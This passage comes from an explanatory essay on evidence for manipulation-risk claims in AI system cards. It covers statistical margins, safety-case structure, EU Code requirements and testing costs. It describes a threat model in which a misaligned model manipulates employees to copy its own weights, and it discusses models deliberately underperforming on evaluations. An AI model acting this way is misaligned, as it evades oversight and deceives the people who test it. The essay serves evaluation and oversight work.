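An equivalence test is stricter, because the interval has to lie within the margin on both sides (here, between −5 and 5). A developer would need one to claim that two versions of a model behave the same, but for a safety claim only the upper side matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used equivalence tests to check whether the software around a model changed the model's safety scores. It set the margin at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence, so in the other 8, developers could not assume that a safety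 score would carry over from one setup to another.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives a reason for its margin, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying a margin to a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. For fraud, the developer could base the margin on the number of additional victims. If it expects criminals to hold 10,000 conversations with the model despite its safeguards, a 5-point increase in the payment rate would mean 500 more victims. If 100 more would be unacceptable, the margin has to be 1 point. With payment rates around 20% and no true difference between the models, a study needs about 1,000 people per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase, and about 25,000 per model for a 1-point increase.

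A developer that never set a margin can still report what its data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin that the results support. For the second row of the table, the developer could write that an increase of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely. Readers could then judge whether 3.5 points is too large an increase.

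Finally, the tests have to cover the plausible routes to harm, such as fraud, emotional dependence and propaganda. The developer would need a separate test and margin for each route, and one bad result would defeat the broad claim.

A broad reassurance is hard to support even when it is true, because the model has to pass every test. Suppose a harmless model faces ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of correctly clearing it. It has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰). Raising that to 80% requires each test to have about a 98% chance of clearing the model, which takes roughly twice as many participants per test. A developer who can run only three tests should name the three routes tested and leave out the word "cannot". The developer could then write in the system card: "With refusals removed, the model was at most 5 points more effective than its predecessor on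 the three routes we tested."

### The structure of a safety case

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to organise such arguments. It considers a model that has acquired its own goals and manipulates employees of the company that built it, for example to obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine how it works). The paper's safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the model will not copy itself outside the company, and divides it into smaller ones. For example, one smaller claim is that the model won't do this by hacking, and another is that it won't do it by manipulating staff. An argument then connects each smaller claim to its evidence.

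A company can argue that its model is unable to manipulate staff, that controls would stop an attempt, or that the model would not try. The first argument requires tests of the model's ability, and the second requires tests of the company's monitoring and other defences. Dassanayake and colleagues think current methods are largely insufficient to support the third. System cards could make the same distinction when they report refusals. If a criminal is giving the model orders, the third argument helps only if the model refuses and the criminal can't get round the refusal.

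Dassanayake and colleagues say that a direct argument about a model's ability should use human participants, realistic settings and checks that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. One check is to add random noise to the model's internal numerical values. This should steadily worsen performance, but if the model is deliberately underperforming, its performance may improve at first.

They also want a limit fixed in advance, such as 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet it, a company would need about 4,600 independent attempts without a success, because 0.999 to the power of 4,600 is about 0.01. With one success, it would need about 6,600. Such a limit makes sense for actions that people almost never take, such as handing over a model's weights. It would not suit the imagined payment experiment, where 10% of participants paid after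 a polite request, because any persuader would exceed the limit. For that task, a comparison with an acceptable alternative is more informative.

A company can also argue indirectly, by showing that a model lacks a skill that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest long-term planning, awareness of its own situation, and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want. They consider this weaker than direct testing, since a model may find another way to succeed. Their caution seems justified. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested persuaders on a perfectly rational program and then on human participants in the same task, and concluded that models can persuade people without this kind of planning. A low score for theory of mind would therefore be poor evidence that a model can't manipulate anyone.

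### What the EU Code asks for

Many of these requirements also appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

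Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess. The code describes it as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This particularly includes conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A payment game involves deception over several turns, but it leaves out large populations, high-stakes decision-makers and messages tailored to personal data, so a company that used only this game would leave most of the definition untested. The companies and the Commission are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting about how to identify scenarios for this risk.

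The code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test. A company can support it with large samples, measures of statistical power and close reading of transcripts. A company can help show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same methods.

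The list does not include construct validity. A company could run thousands of payment games, describe how they differ from real fraud and share its code, yet never show that the game measures manipulation. A score can't be a good guide to behaviour towards people without some evidence about people, so the requirement for external validity closes part of this gap if regulators apply it strictly, but not if they accept a description of the differences as sufficient.

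The code is more specific about elicitation. Companies have to test the model with as much skill as likely misusers would have and with the tools it will have in ordinary use, and they have to minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Their testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough support to find refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too. If a company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

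Companies must also define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin below the level they consider unacceptable. This margin must allow for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It is broader than the margin in a non-inferiority test, which covers only the difference between two results, but to set either one a company must decide how much error it can tolerate.

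Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the imagined payment model, one such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way around its refusals. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five transcripts are enough to show that a target pays anyone who asks, but too few to estimate how often the scorer makes mistakes.

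The code lets a company skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This resembles a non-inferiority test and has the same weakness if the benchmark is poor. A new model that refuses more payment games would score lower and might seem to qualify, even if it were better at manipulating people once someone removed its refusals. The code offers some protection by also requiring that the company have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. Comparing helpful-only versions of the two models would be a better check.

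### Cost, ethics and deadlines

No developer can run every experiment described here for every model. At an assumed £13 per person for pay and bonuses, the hypothetical comparison of 2,000 people would have a manageable direct cost of £26,000. But ten comparisons with a 1-point margin, each with 25,000 people per model, would cost £6.5 million and take far longer to run.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, proposes testing in tiers and reserving the more costly safety evaluations for certain models. Simulated games with an alert threshold could serve as the first tier. Until human results show that the threshold rarely misses a dangerous increase, the developer should also run human experiments on some randomly chosen low-scoring models, because testing only the high scorers would never reveal the increases that the threshold missed.

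Ethical limits are harder to overcome with more funding. Researchers can't put anyone's savings at risk, so they have to use small stakes or stop a conversation as soon as someone agrees to a harmful act. Records of real fraud can add evidence about larger losses, though they rarely show what would have happened without the model. Some uncertainty about the worst cases will remain, and a developer can say so without implying that the risk is large or negligible.

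Release deadlines limit the evidence a developer can collect, but they don't change how that evidence should be interpreted. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. That is long enough to run an online experiment that has already been designed, but not to measure whether people still hold a belief three months later. The developer could test an early version while training continues, then check whether the final version differs in any important way. It could also release the model to fewer people at first and publish the later results as an update.

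When a company runs out of time for testing, the honest course is to state which inference the evidence supports and explain its decision separately. It might write that it has not measured the model's effect on people, that the model did better than its predecessor in simulated games, and that it is adding safeguards as a precaution. Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest further details that take little effort to include, such as what the developer asked the model to do and how closely the model's scores follow its general capability. A company can report all of this without a finished theory of manipulation, and it can release a model while acknowledging that uncertainty remains after testing.

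The table lists sentences of the kind that appear in system cards, with the evidence each would require.

| Sentence in a system card | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model won 60% of payment games." | The number of games, the name of the target model, and a check of the scorer against transcripts |
| "The model is more manipulative than its predecessor." | Larger effects on people in several tasks, and evidence that manipulative tactics caused them |
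| "We found no significant increase in manipulation." | The interval for the difference, with its upper end below a margin chosen in advance |
| "The model did not reach our threshold." | A description of the results that would have reached it, and strong elicitation without refusals |
| "Our safeguards prevent harmful manipulation." | Determined attempts to get past the safeguards, and monitoring after release |
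| "The model poses a low risk of manipulation." | Upper limits for each plausible route to harm, evidence about likely use, and a reason for calling the remaining risk low |
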